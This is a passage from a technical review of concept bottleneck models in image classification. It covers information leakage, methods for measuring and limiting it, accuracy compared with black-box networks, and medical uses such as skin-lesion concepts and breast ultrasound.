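I(z; x) = I(z; c) + I(z; x | c).

The first part is information about the concepts, and the second is everything else. The minimal model penalizes only the second part, while Galliamov and colleagues penalize both and rely on the other terms in their objective to preserve the first. Those terms also reward information about the label, so whether training removes the second part depends on the weight β of the penalty. In the hospital example, encoding the hospital takes one bit and provides 0.19 bits of information about the label. By this rough calculation, training would remove the hospital only if β were above 0.19.

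Galliamov and colleagues report less leakage and more effective corrections. They also emphasise gains in accuracy, such as an increase from 70.8% to 72.7% for a jointly trained soft model on the bird dataset, though several of their models lost accuracy on a dataset of animals. Higher accuracy is weak evidence of either more or less leakage, since leakage can itself raise accuracy.

### Leakage scores

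Mutual information is hard to estimate when a concept is represented by a vector. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested an estimate of how much information concept embeddings encode beyond their concepts, mainly on synthetic data where they could control the leakage. The estimate followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it.

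Debole and colleagues measure leakage through accuracy. They add concepts one at a time, starting with those whose true values correlate least with the label, and at each step compare how well the learned scores and the true values predict the label. The leakage score is the average amount by which the learned scores do better, with negative differences counted as zero. If the differences for three concepts were 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05, the average would be (0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.13 before rescaling. Starting with the least relevant concepts makes leakage easier to see, because their true values offer little help in predicting the label. In their example, a model uses the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team because the name helps it predict "male". However, the score can miss leakage if the learned concepts are also inaccurate, because the errors lower the accuracy that leakage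 raises.

A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues computed two leakage scores for four designs, with one run per design. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that predicted concepts carry about the label, and interconcept leakage is the extra information they carry about one another.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
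|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model looks nearly perfect on leakage, but Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Because the label doesn't depend on the concept scores, there is no reason for them to encode extra information about it.

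### Meaningless concepts that work

A cruder test replaces the concepts with nonsense, but its results are hard to dismiss. Tapli and colleagues got over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random strings of letters as concepts, and again using vocabulary from Roman law. Both steps of a label-free model are linear, so a single matrix can replace them.

The names of the concepts don't affect what the label predictor can recover from their scores. Suppose an image has two activations, 3 and 1, and two "concepts" are named after random strings. The first concept's score is the first activation plus twice the second, and the other's is twice the first activation minus the second, so both scores are 5. The label predictor can recover the activations exactly, as (5 + 2 × 5)/5 = 3 and (2 × 5 − 5)/5 = 1, and then classify the image as the black-box network would.

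*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to large networks. A network may have thousands of activations that vary together in far fewer independent ways. If the activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random concepts are generally enough to recover all of them, even if a reversible nonlinear function is applied to each concept score. A concept list much shorter than the list of activations can therefore fail to restrict the information that reaches the label predictor.

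Tapli and colleagues respond by adding a non-linear step between the activations and the concepts, so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. This prevents one form of leakage, but others may remain. The new layer learns to reproduce a vision-language model's similarity scores, each of which is a linear function of that model's image vector. Given the scores for enough random phrases, a linear label predictor could still reconstruct much of the vector.

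They also propose checking a list of concepts before training. They turn each image's similarities to the concepts into shares that add up to 1 and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts take most of the total. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal shares have 1.39. Relevant lists tend to give lower entropy than random ones. The check can screen out irrelevant concepts such as Roman law, but low entropy doesn't show that a concept is visible, since "average life-span 11-15 years" could take a large share for a photograph of a Labrador.

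### Concepts that are wrong without leaking

A post-hoc model's concept layer can be unfaithful even without leakage, when the label predictor uses no information beyond the concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the images the model will be used for.

They identify two causes. The first is a difference between the images that taught the concept and those in the task, such as learning "striped" from photographs of fabric and applying it to birds. A result from learning theory bounds the damage:

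error on task images ≤ error on concept images + ½ × (divergence between the two sets) + smaller terms.

Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart gives an estimate of the divergence. If the classifier succeeds easily, the concept layer may be unreliable on the task. The bound gives only a maximum, so a large divergence does not prove that the layer fails. The bound also assumes that the concept means the same thing in both sets.

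The second cause is systematic error in automatic labels. Random mistakes in labeling "clouds" tend to cancel out over many images, but if a vision-language model applies the label whenever an image contains sky, the layer learns to detect sky. The pattern of mistakes therefore matters more than their number. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that their measures of both problems revealed failures that did not show up in accuracy, including on a synthetic dataset with known concepts.

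### Corrections that stop working on noisy images

Leakage can also stay hidden until test images differ from the training images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random black and white specks to test images and then corrected the model's concept predictions. A person can still recognise a bird through some noise, so human corrections should be valuable here.

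In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, noise cut accuracy on bird images from 71% to 14%, but correcting every concept raised it to 98%, the same as correcting every concept on clean images. In a post-hoc model with a side channel, noise cut accuracy from 72% to 4%, and correcting every concept raised it to only 50%, compared with 88% when the same was done on clean images.

In the ordinary model, correcting a concept to "present" always sets it to the same number, so once every concept is corrected, the prediction no longer depends on the noisy image. A model with a side channel still uses numbers computed from that image. Concept embeddings have the same weakness, because the model computes the vector for "present" from the image too. The noise makes these numbers unlike anything in training, and they distort the prediction whatever the user enters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call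 this leakage poisoning.

Their solution, MixCEM, splits each concept's vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a part r(x) that depends on the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × r(x).

Here H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the probability is 0.5. At a probability of 0.9, 53% of the image-specific part passes through, and at 0.6, only 3% does. The method assumes that noisy images make concept predictions uncertain, so less of the image-specific part passes through when leakage becomes dangerous. During training, the method also drops some image-specific parts at random and requires the fixed parts to predict the label from the true concepts by themselves.

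When an expert corrected concepts on noisy images, MixCEM's accuracy improved much more than that of the other models that allow leakage. The gap was as large as about 48 percentage points, over a concept embedding model on an animal dataset with most concepts removed. Corrections don't always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on clean images, and they can't help if the noise stops the expert from recognising the concept.

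The gate depends on the model being uncertain when something is wrong. A hospital's metal marker could make the model confident about a bone spur, and the gate would still let the leaked information through. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did test a misleading cue, using Koh and colleagues' bird images with shuffled backgrounds. With an incomplete concept list, MixCEM beat its main rival by more than 10 percentage points after all concepts were corrected. With the complete list and no corrections, however, a probabilistic model without image-specific vectors did better than MixCEM.

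### The case for leakage

A year later, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People won't use a model that gives up much accuracy for the sake of interpretability.
2. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack.
3. A model without leakage can't use that information, so it will be inaccurate.
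4. Leakage need not spoil concept accuracy or corrections, if the model keeps the leaked information apart from the concepts.
5. Researchers should therefore control leakage instead of removing it.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation divides into a part that a correction changes and a remainder, R, and two conditions hold. Sufficiency requires the remainders together to contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack, I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). Localisation requires whatever a concept itself contributes to the label to be in the part that corrections change.

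To encourage both, training adds a penalty for label errors made when every concept has its true value. In an ordinary bottleneck, this amounts to independent training. With a remainder, the lowest achievable penalty is the uncertainty about the label given c and R, which equals

H(y | c) − I(y; R | c).

The model can't change the first term, so reducing the penalty increases the second, which is sufficiency. However, this proof assumes localisation, and for that assumption Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. Using the corrected value directly is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

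On the bird dataset, using 22 of the 112 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well (areas under the ROC curve of 0.937 and 0.939), and the larger model gained more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two training runs of the ordinary bottleneck. Without the new penalty, only 2.0 matched.

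These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that critics who call leaky models "uninterpretable" rarely give a testable definition of the word, and that experts also give partial explanations.

### A reply for safety-critical use

The paper grants that leakage may carry shortcuts and weaken corrections on shifted data. It says it won't try to disprove these concerns, and sets them aside because shortcuts affect all neural networks. For a hospital, this leaves out the main question. Shortcuts in black-box networks are a reason to want a concept model, because a radiologist could notice a shortcut in a list of concepts but not among 500 unnamed activations.

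Worse, the definition of benign leakage allows shortcuts and can even require them. In the hospital example, the hospital predicts severity among knees with spurs, and the "bone spur" concept doesn't capture this information. Under sufficiency, the remainder should hold all such information, so it should encode the hospital. This doesn't violate localisation, because the hospital isn't a named concept. The model would respond properly to every correction and still grade patients partly by where they had their x-ray. If the general hospital later opened a specialist clinic, the grades would be wrong, and correcting the concepts wouldn't fix them.

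The matching weights are less reassuring than they seem, because the unnamed activations could dominate a prediction without any of them reaching the top five. Five weights of 2 add up to 10, but 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25. The accuracies show that the unnamed activations matter, because the two models must label at least a quarter of the photographs differently.

The label predictor in a leak-free model uses only the concept values, so those values fully explain the second step, even if concepts are missing and the prediction is poor. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that such a model, like a leaky one, explains its predictions only partially is therefore not quite right. Ordinary testing also reveals poor accuracy, while a model that relies on a hidden shortcut may pass every test on data from the same hospitals.

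This doesn't make a bottleneck with 47.6% accuracy safe to use, but it suggests that a safety-critical model should keep any leaked information in one separate channel that a user can switch off, as Havasi and colleagues propose. If switching the channel off changes the label, the named concepts don't support the prediction by themselves, and someone should review the case. Developers could also use those cases to find concepts missing from the list.

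### Does a hierarchy leave more room for leakage?

A hierarchy usually adds concepts, and each added value can carry more information to the label predictor, including leaked information. A single yes-or-no concept allows two patterns. Adding three sub-concepts raises this to 16, or to nine under the consistency rule, which allows sub-concepts only when their parent is present (one pattern with the parent absent and eight with it present). The rule therefore removes some of the added capacity, but most of it remains when measured in bits.

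Hard yes-or-no values don't prevent leakage if training can choose them freely. Eight such values allow 256 patterns, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code. The coarse-to-fine model's indicators may work partly this way, since the pattern of active indicators carries so much information about the species. Concept splitting names some of the leaked information, which is an improvement if the names are right, but its vectors can still carry information that the names don't cover.

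*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) claims the opposite effect for its two-level model, SupCBM. The upper level contains perceptual concepts, which people can see without further reasoning, and each has several descriptive concepts beneath it. The class label supervises the concepts directly, and the model has no separate label predictor. The paper reports that this design eliminates leakage and still lets users correct the concepts.

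Without a trained label predictor, no part of the model can learn to use extra information hidden in the concept scores, which is an advantage. But this advantage doesn't come from the hierarchy, since a flat model could drop the label predictor too. Supervising concepts with the class label also brings back the problem with the majority-vote bird labels, because a concept predictor can fit its targets just by recognising the species.

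Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Models provide better evidence that a hierarchy can help. Random phrases worked much less well as concepts when each fork in the tree had only a few of them. The small number of concepts behind each decision limited leakage, so a hierarchy helps only if it keeps that number small.

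## Accuracy compared with black-box networks

Using few concepts limits leakage, but it can also deprive the label predictor of information it needs. Suppose 100 patients have identical concept values, but 70 have disease A and 30 have disease B. A label predictor that receives only those values must give all of them the same diagnosis. The best choice is A, which still produces 30 errors, and more training cannot reduce that number.

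A black-box network may be more accurate than a concept bottleneck model because it can use any information in the image, including a texture that isn't on the concept list.

| Texture | Disease A | Disease B | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 57 | 3 | A | 3 |
| Absent | 13 | 27 | B | 13 |

The black-box network can get down to 16 errors, so the bottleneck costs 14 correct diagnoses in every 100.

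In general, the lowest possible error rates are

- from the true concepts: 1 − average of max_y P(y | c)
- from the image: 1 − average of max_y P(y | x)

which here are 0.30 and 0.16. The bottleneck loses nothing if the concepts carry everything that the image reveals about the label. This is the condition I(y; x | c) = 0 that Havasi and colleagues set for a bottleneck without leakage. Strictly, accuracy can survive even when the condition fails. If the texture split the patients into 50 with 40 cases of A and 50 with 30 cases of A, the best answer would be A for both groups, and the black-box network would also make 30 errors. The texture would improve its probabilities but not its answers.

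### Complete concepts, imperfect models

A complete list of concepts doesn't guarantee an accurate model, because the label predictor also has to be able to express the rule that links concepts to labels. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* gives the example of a label that is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear label predictor with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b would need

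- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, for one concept alone
- b < 0, for neither
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, for both

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be positive, which contradicts the last condition. A small neural network could learn the rule, but it would be harder to interpret than a list of weights.

Errors in predicting the concepts can also lower accuracy. On the bird dataset, the majority-vote concepts determine the species exactly, so Marcou and colleagues treat the list of 112 concepts as complete. A bottleneck that loses accuracy there must therefore lose it mainly through concept errors. Koh and colleagues' independent model got 3.4% of concept values wrong. If those errors were independent, only 0.966¹¹² ≈ 2% of photographs would have all 112 values right. In practice, errors probably cluster in the difficult photographs, and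 the label predictor can tolerate some of them, but small errors in many concepts still accumulate.

Marcou and colleagues train a linear classifier on the true concept values to find out which problem a model has. Margeloiu and colleagues ran a similar check on the knee x-rays. The label predictor was far more accurate with the true concept values than with the predicted ones, which suggested that the problem was in the concept predictor.

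### The 2020 results

Networks trained to predict labels directly from images had long been more accurate than early attribute-based classifiers such as Kumar's and Lampert's, so it seemed that using concepts reduces accuracy. Koh and colleagues challenged this with the results below. The knee figures are root mean square errors on the scale from 0 to 3, and the bird figures are the share of photographs whose species the model misidentified.

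| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black-box network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Black-box network without a narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Multi-task network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The main black-box network has the same narrow layer as the bottleneck models, but its training doesn't use the concepts. Removing that layer made almost no difference, so the layer didn't handicap the network.

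On the knee dataset, the joint model's error was about 5% lower than the black-box network's. However, the multi-task network, which learns to predict the concepts but doesn't have to use them, achieved about 70% of that improvement. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the extra annotations rather than the bottleneck. On the bird dataset, the joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the black-box network and 3.7 points less accurate than the multi-task network. The independent model, whose concept predictor is trained without using label errors, was 6.5 points less accurate than the black-box network.

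Concepts were most valuable when training images were scarce. On the knees, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the black-box network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear regression. If the label depends on the d input numbers only through k concepts, then with a large training set

(excess error of the independent bottleneck) / (excess error of the standard model) ≤ ( (k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² ),

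where excess error is the error above the lowest achievable, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the label and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1 = 0.1. The advantage shrinks as the concepts get noisier. It didn't appear on the birds, where the black-box network and the joint model were more accurate than the other bottlenecks at every size of training set.

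### The same network with and without concepts

Several papers from 2026 compare concept models with a black-box network of the same design. The baseline in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* uses the architecture of a concept embedding model but no concept annotations. The table shows task accuracy.

| Dataset | Black box | Ordinary bottleneck | Concept embeddings | Hierarchical |
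|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | 94% | 23% | 92% | 92% |
| Coloured shapes | 89% | 78% | 89% | 87% |
| Birds (CUB) | 80% | 65% | 76% | 74% |
| Animals | 98% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| PseudoKitchens | 67% | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| ImageNet | 77% | 77% | 79% | 78% |

The ordinary bottleneck was 71 percentage points less accurate than the black-box network on the digits, where its two concepts can't determine the sum. On the birds, the ordinary bottleneck trailed the black-box network by 15 points and the hierarchical model trailed it by six. On the animals and kitchens, the ordinary bottleneck came within a point of the black-box network.

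The tie on ImageNet looks suspicious. The given concepts were 55 broad categories such as "plant" and "tool". All classes have the same number of test images, so a model that used only the true values of its concepts would need at least 770 different combinations of them to reach 77% on 1,000 classes. Broad categories from a taxonomy are unlikely to provide that many, since different breeds of dog would mostly share the same values. If the ordinary bottleneck used these 55 concepts, its scores must have leaked a great deal. (The ImageNet figures also come from a single training run.)

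De Santis and colleagues made leakage harder by limiting how many concepts contribute to a prediction. The table compares their model and a label-free model with the black-box network. "Five" means that, on average, about five concepts account for 95% of the total contribution. "Looser" is the mean accuracy over six limits from five to 30 concepts.

| Dataset | Black box | De Santis, five | De Santis, looser | Label-free, five | Label-free, looser |
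|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 58.1% | 71.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 61.4% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

With short explanations, the better of these two models lost three to seven percentage points of accuracy, with the largest loss on the medical images. Because some lesion types are much rarer than others, De Santis and colleagues also averaged accuracy over the seven types, and the gap was still 5.2 points. The label-free model lost 14 to 19 points. A claim that concept bottleneck models match black-box networks therefore means little without the number of concepts used for each prediction.

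### Which black box?

The comparisons above hold the network fixed, which isolates the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. A hospital choosing a product would instead need to know how much accuracy it would give up relative to the best model it could buy. Tapli and colleagues tested several image networks on 100 ImageNet classes, and their results show how much these two losses can differ. The first column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen network, and the second gives the accuracy of a concept model on the same network, with concept scores learned from CLIP.

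| Image network | Linear classifier | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 89.2% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 95.8% |

On ResNet-50, an older network that many papers still use, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. The ResNet-50 concept model is 7.4 points less accurate than the best classifier in the table. The concept model on Perception Encoder is 4.5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 classifier, so an author who chose that baseline could report that concepts improve accuracy.

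The accuracy loss also depends on which model supplies the concept scores. When Tapli and colleagues replaced CLIP with SAIL, another vision-language model, the loss on ResNet-50 grew from 2.1 points to 5.7. A linear classifier on a frozen network is also a fairly lenient baseline, because training the whole network for the task might give a more accurate black box.

The appropriate baseline for a model built on CLIP is CLIP's own image vector. The coarse-to-fine model reaches 77.8% accuracy on the bird images, which is about four points below that baseline but higher than De Santis and colleagues' black-box network.

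Differences between the underlying networks also weaken comparisons between concept models. Tapli and colleagues report 81.6% on ImageNet for their model and 72.0% for the label-free model, but theirs uses Perception Encoder and the label-free figure comes from a ResNet-50. Even networks with the same name may not be equivalent. Tapli and colleagues' bird model reached 86.7% with a ResNet-18, ten points above the black-box ResNet-18 in De Santis and colleagues' experiments. A bottleneck is unlikely to have added ten points, so the two networks were probably trained differently.

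### Winning the accuracy back

The simplest way to improve accuracy is to let more concepts contribute. Loosening the limit raised the label-free model's accuracy on the birds by 13 percentage points. But when De Santis and colleagues replaced their own model's concepts with random words, accuracy was about the same once ten or more concepts contributed. The real concepts had a clear advantage only with about three to five, so adding more gives users a longer explanation to read and less reason to believe that the concepts' names matter.

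High accuracy with very few concepts can be misleading as well. The original VLG-CBM nearly matched the black-box network on the birds with an average of 1.5 contributing concepts, but random words used as concepts did equally well. VLG-CBM labels a concept as present only in images of the classes assigned to that concept, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. When De Santis and colleagues annotated every concept on all the images, accuracy fell substantially.

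Tapli and colleagues use distillation to improve accuracy without changing the concept list. A black-box classifier acts as a teacher, and the label predictor learns to reproduce the teacher's scores for every class as well as the correct label. If the teacher gives a photograph 70% for "husky" and 25% for "malamute", the label predictor also learns that the two look alike. On the 100 ImageNet classes, distillation raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, closing about a third of the gap to the teacher's 91.3%. On Places365, a collection of scenes, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, closing about an eighth of the gap to the teacher's 47.3%.

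These models include Tapli and colleagues' non-linear step, so their accuracy depends more on the choice of concepts. Using random strings as concepts lowers their accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points on the ImageNet classes. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that the non-linear step itself lowers accuracy and that distilled models still need testing for leakage.

Residual paths recover more accuracy because they supply information that the concepts lack. The hybrid version of the post-hoc model, for example, has a second predictor that takes the frozen network's activations and adds its output to the concept-based prediction. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, this raised accuracy from 65% to 73% on the bird dataset and from 16% to 52% on PseudoKitchens. More than two thirds of the hybrid's accuracy on PseudoKitchens therefore depends on the second predictor, whose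 contribution would not appear in a list of concept contributions. The incremental residual model, a 2024 variant, tries to match the directions added by its residual path with further named concepts afterwards.

Like any side channel, the residual in Marcou and colleagues' model may reduce how much concept corrections change the prediction. Ideally, the residual should depend on the concepts, so that corrections reach it, without duplicating them.

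*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* adds a training penalty for any difference between the model's predictions with and without the side channel. Without the penalty, the most accurate models relied heavily on their side channels, even on a digit-addition task where the concepts were sufficient to predict the label and some of the label predictors were flexible enough not to need a side channel.

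Penalising a model's reliance on the side channel can reduce that reliance with little loss of accuracy. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the best linear model with a side channel reached 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel values. With it, they belonged to concepts such as "gray hair", and the model also responded better to corrections. But a stronger penalty can reduce accuracy more. On digit addition, the accurate linear models depended almost wholly on the side channel, and those that didn't use it were very inaccurate, because a linear rule can't add digits from yes-or-no concepts. The side channel was making up for a label predictor that was too simple, and a more flexible predictor would have been a better fix.

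### When the background changes

Concepts might also help a model stay accurate when test images differ from the training images. In Koh and colleagues' test with shuffled backgrounds, the black-box network misclassified 62.7% of the images, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one.

Koh and colleagues explain that each species appeared against only one type of background in training, but species with different backgrounds share each concept. Each concept belongs to at least ten species, so "black wings" appeared against at least ten types of scene. The background therefore predicted the species perfectly but predicted any single concept much less well. This protected the bottlenecks only partly, and they still misclassified nearly half the birds. Koh and colleagues warn that the result depends on which concepts are used and on what changes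 between training and testing, and they wouldn't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help.

The protection disappears when a concept is correlated with a misleading cue. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested this with coloured digits. The models had to tell odd numbers from even ones, and colour was a reliable clue in training. At test time the researchers reversed the link, so all the even digits were green. Every model failed, including one whose label predictor followed a causal graph in which the number, not its colour, determines whether it is even. The graph restricted how the model used its concepts but couldn't stop the concept predictor from learning the shortcut. The graph did help once someone supplied the correct number. The causal model's accuracy then rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model tested.

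Sometimes the misleading cue is on the concept list, where a person can find it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested two concept models on landbirds and waterbirds, and both relied on background concepts. Retraining them with only the concepts that describe birds raised accuracy on the hardest combinations of bird and background by 6 to 13 percentage points.

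Deleting the background concepts' weights without retraining was much less reliable. Accuracy rose by 40 points for landbirds over water but fell by 53 points for waterbirds over water, because the remaining concepts gave too little evidence for a waterbird. Kazmierczak and colleagues also deleted background concepts without retraining and got a better result, so the outcome seems to depend on how much the model has learned from its other concepts.

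Earlier studies disagreed about whether concepts help with small changes to an image. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard classifier with a post-hoc bottleneck on the same ResNet-50. They used an image generator either to shift the whole picture slightly or to switch individual concepts on or off. On birds, the concept model changed its label more often at every strength of both kinds of change, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference with five of 15 concepts switched was statistically significant. On a simpler ten-class dataset, both models hardly ever changed their labels.

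Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck doesn't make a model robust by itself. But the one significant difference is hard to interpret. If the generator changes five of a bird's 15 attributes, the picture may show a different species, and a model that relied on those attributes would be right to change its answer.

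## Concept models in medicine and other safety-critical work

A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy from a concept bottleneck model if the concepts helped doctors catch mistakes. The argument that concepts do help has four premises, and each needs different evidence.

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Clinicians use these concepts to reach the diagnosis | Guidelines that list the concepts, and clinicians who agree on which images show them |
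| The model's label depends on the concepts | A design without a side channel, and tests for leakage |
| When the label is wrong, a concept score is wrong too | Concept errors measured on images from other hospitals, where shortcuts stop working |
| A person can spot the wrong concept and correct it | Corrections by real clinicians that improve the diagnosis |

The premises can fail separately. A model could use the right vocabulary, respond to every correction and score every listed concept correctly, but still misdiagnose a patient because the sign that mattered isn't on its list, and the doctor would find no score to correct.

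### Rudin's argument and the main reply

Rudin objects that explanations added afterwards can be wrong about what a black-box network did, and this objection applies directly to hospitals. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* gives the example of a heatmap, which may highlight the edge of a lung nodule but doesn't show the radiologist whether the network responded to spikes, lobes, an irregular margin or the texture. Rudin concludes that developers should build an interpretable model from the start for high-stakes decisions. She also rejects the idea that this generally reduces accuracy, though her case is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as age and past arrests. Images are harder, because a single pixel means little by itself.

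The main reply is that patients need correct diagnoses more than explained ones. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years without knowing how it worked, because experience showed that it was effective. By the same reasoning, a hospital should choose whichever system makes the fewest harmful mistakes in careful tests.

This is a good reply if the tests resemble the conditions in which the system will work, but they often don't. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* tested networks on chest x-rays from several hospital systems. It also tested a trivial model that ignored the x-rays and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system's training data. Such a model can score well. Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 x-rays each, and 300 patients have pneumonia at one but only 20 at the other. Ranking everyone from the first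 hospital above everyone from the second gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.76. A network that only recognised the hospital could get the same score, but it couldn't tell which patients within either hospital had pneumonia.

Both sides of the argument therefore need tests at hospitals that supplied no training images. Of the medical concept models below, only one, a breast ultrasound system, has been tested this way on a large scale, and it isn't a strict bottleneck.

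### Do clinicians agree on the concepts?

Medicine has many ready-made lists of concepts. *MorphoNet*, which presents a hierarchical model for skin lesions, includes the seven-point checklist among the criteria dermatologists commonly use. In the checklist's standard form, an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and atypical blood vessels score 2 points each. Irregular streaks, irregular dots, irregular blotches and signs of regression score 1 each, and a total of 3 or more suggests melanoma. The checklist is in effect a linear label predictor with hand-set weights.

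For a wider range of skin diseases, *SkinCon* (2023) provides 48 concepts that two dermatologists chose from their clinical vocabulary and a standard textbook. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) tests how well these concepts predict nine diagnostic categories. It combines four sources into a dataset five times the size of SkinCon and compares the concepts' performance with that of deep visual features. It finds that good classification needs several kinds of concept, such as shapes and colours, and that some of the 48 are redundant. This test measures how useful a concept is separately from how well a model can detect it, whereas most accuracy figures combine the two.

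A shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee that two doctors will apply it the same way. Radiologists describe breast lesions with BI-RADS, a standard system of terms and risk grades. Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, had two radiologists describe the same 620 lesions and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

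κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table compares the kappa for each concept with the model's area under the ROC curve for that concept.

| Concept | Agreement between radiologists (κ) | Model's area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.730 | 0.916 |
| Echo pattern | 0.701 | 0.921 |
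| Shape | 0.675 | 0.901 |
| Orientation | 0.568 | 0.842 |
| Posterior features | 0.309 | 0.616 |

"Posterior features" are changes in the image behind the lesion. Suppose two radiologists each mark a feature on 20% of lesions. They would agree by chance on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of lesions, and a kappa of 0.31 would mean they agree on 78%. But when one radiologist marks the feature, the other would mark it only about 45% of the time.

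The model did worst on the concept that the radiologists disagreed about most. It learned from only one of them, so the other might change many scores even though they match the first radiologist's judgement. Bunnell and colleagues also left out 172 images in which the annotator was unsure about a lesion's location or description, so the data lacked some of the hardest cases.

Radiologists can disagree even more about the overall risk grade. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average kappa of 0.234 when eight radiologists graded 300 cases. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, such as 4A and 4B.

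In SkinCon, a single dermatologist labelled each image, so the dataset has no second set of labels to compare. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examines whether these labels depend on the patient's skin tone. If redness is harder to see on dark skin and the dermatologist marks it less often there, a model will learn to do the same. Its concept accuracy would still look good, because the test labels contain the same bias. The paper also removes near-duplicate photographs, leaving 2,217 of the 3,230 annotated images. Only 242 of those show dark skin, so a concept present in 5% of the dark-skin images would have about 12 examples.

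### Breast ultrasound: corrections that helped and corrections that hurt

Bunnell and colleagues built their model from 8,854 images of 994 women in a registry covering Hawai'i and the Pacific Islands. The model outlines a lesion, scores its five BI-RADS concepts and predicts whether it is cancer. Each concept has only two values, one suggesting a benign lesion and the other cancer. A well-defined margin counts as benign and every other margin as suspicious, so a radiologist can't specify whether a margin is blurred or spiky.

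They compared three label predictors and simulated two kinds of correction to concepts the model had got wrong. A minimal correction moved the score just past the threshold, giving the right answer a probability of 0.51, while a maximal correction raised that probability to 0.99. The table shows the area under the curve for detecting cancer.

| Label predictor | No correction | Corrected to 0.51 | Corrected to 0.99 |
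|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, concepts only | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Non-linear, concepts only | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Non-linear, with a side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

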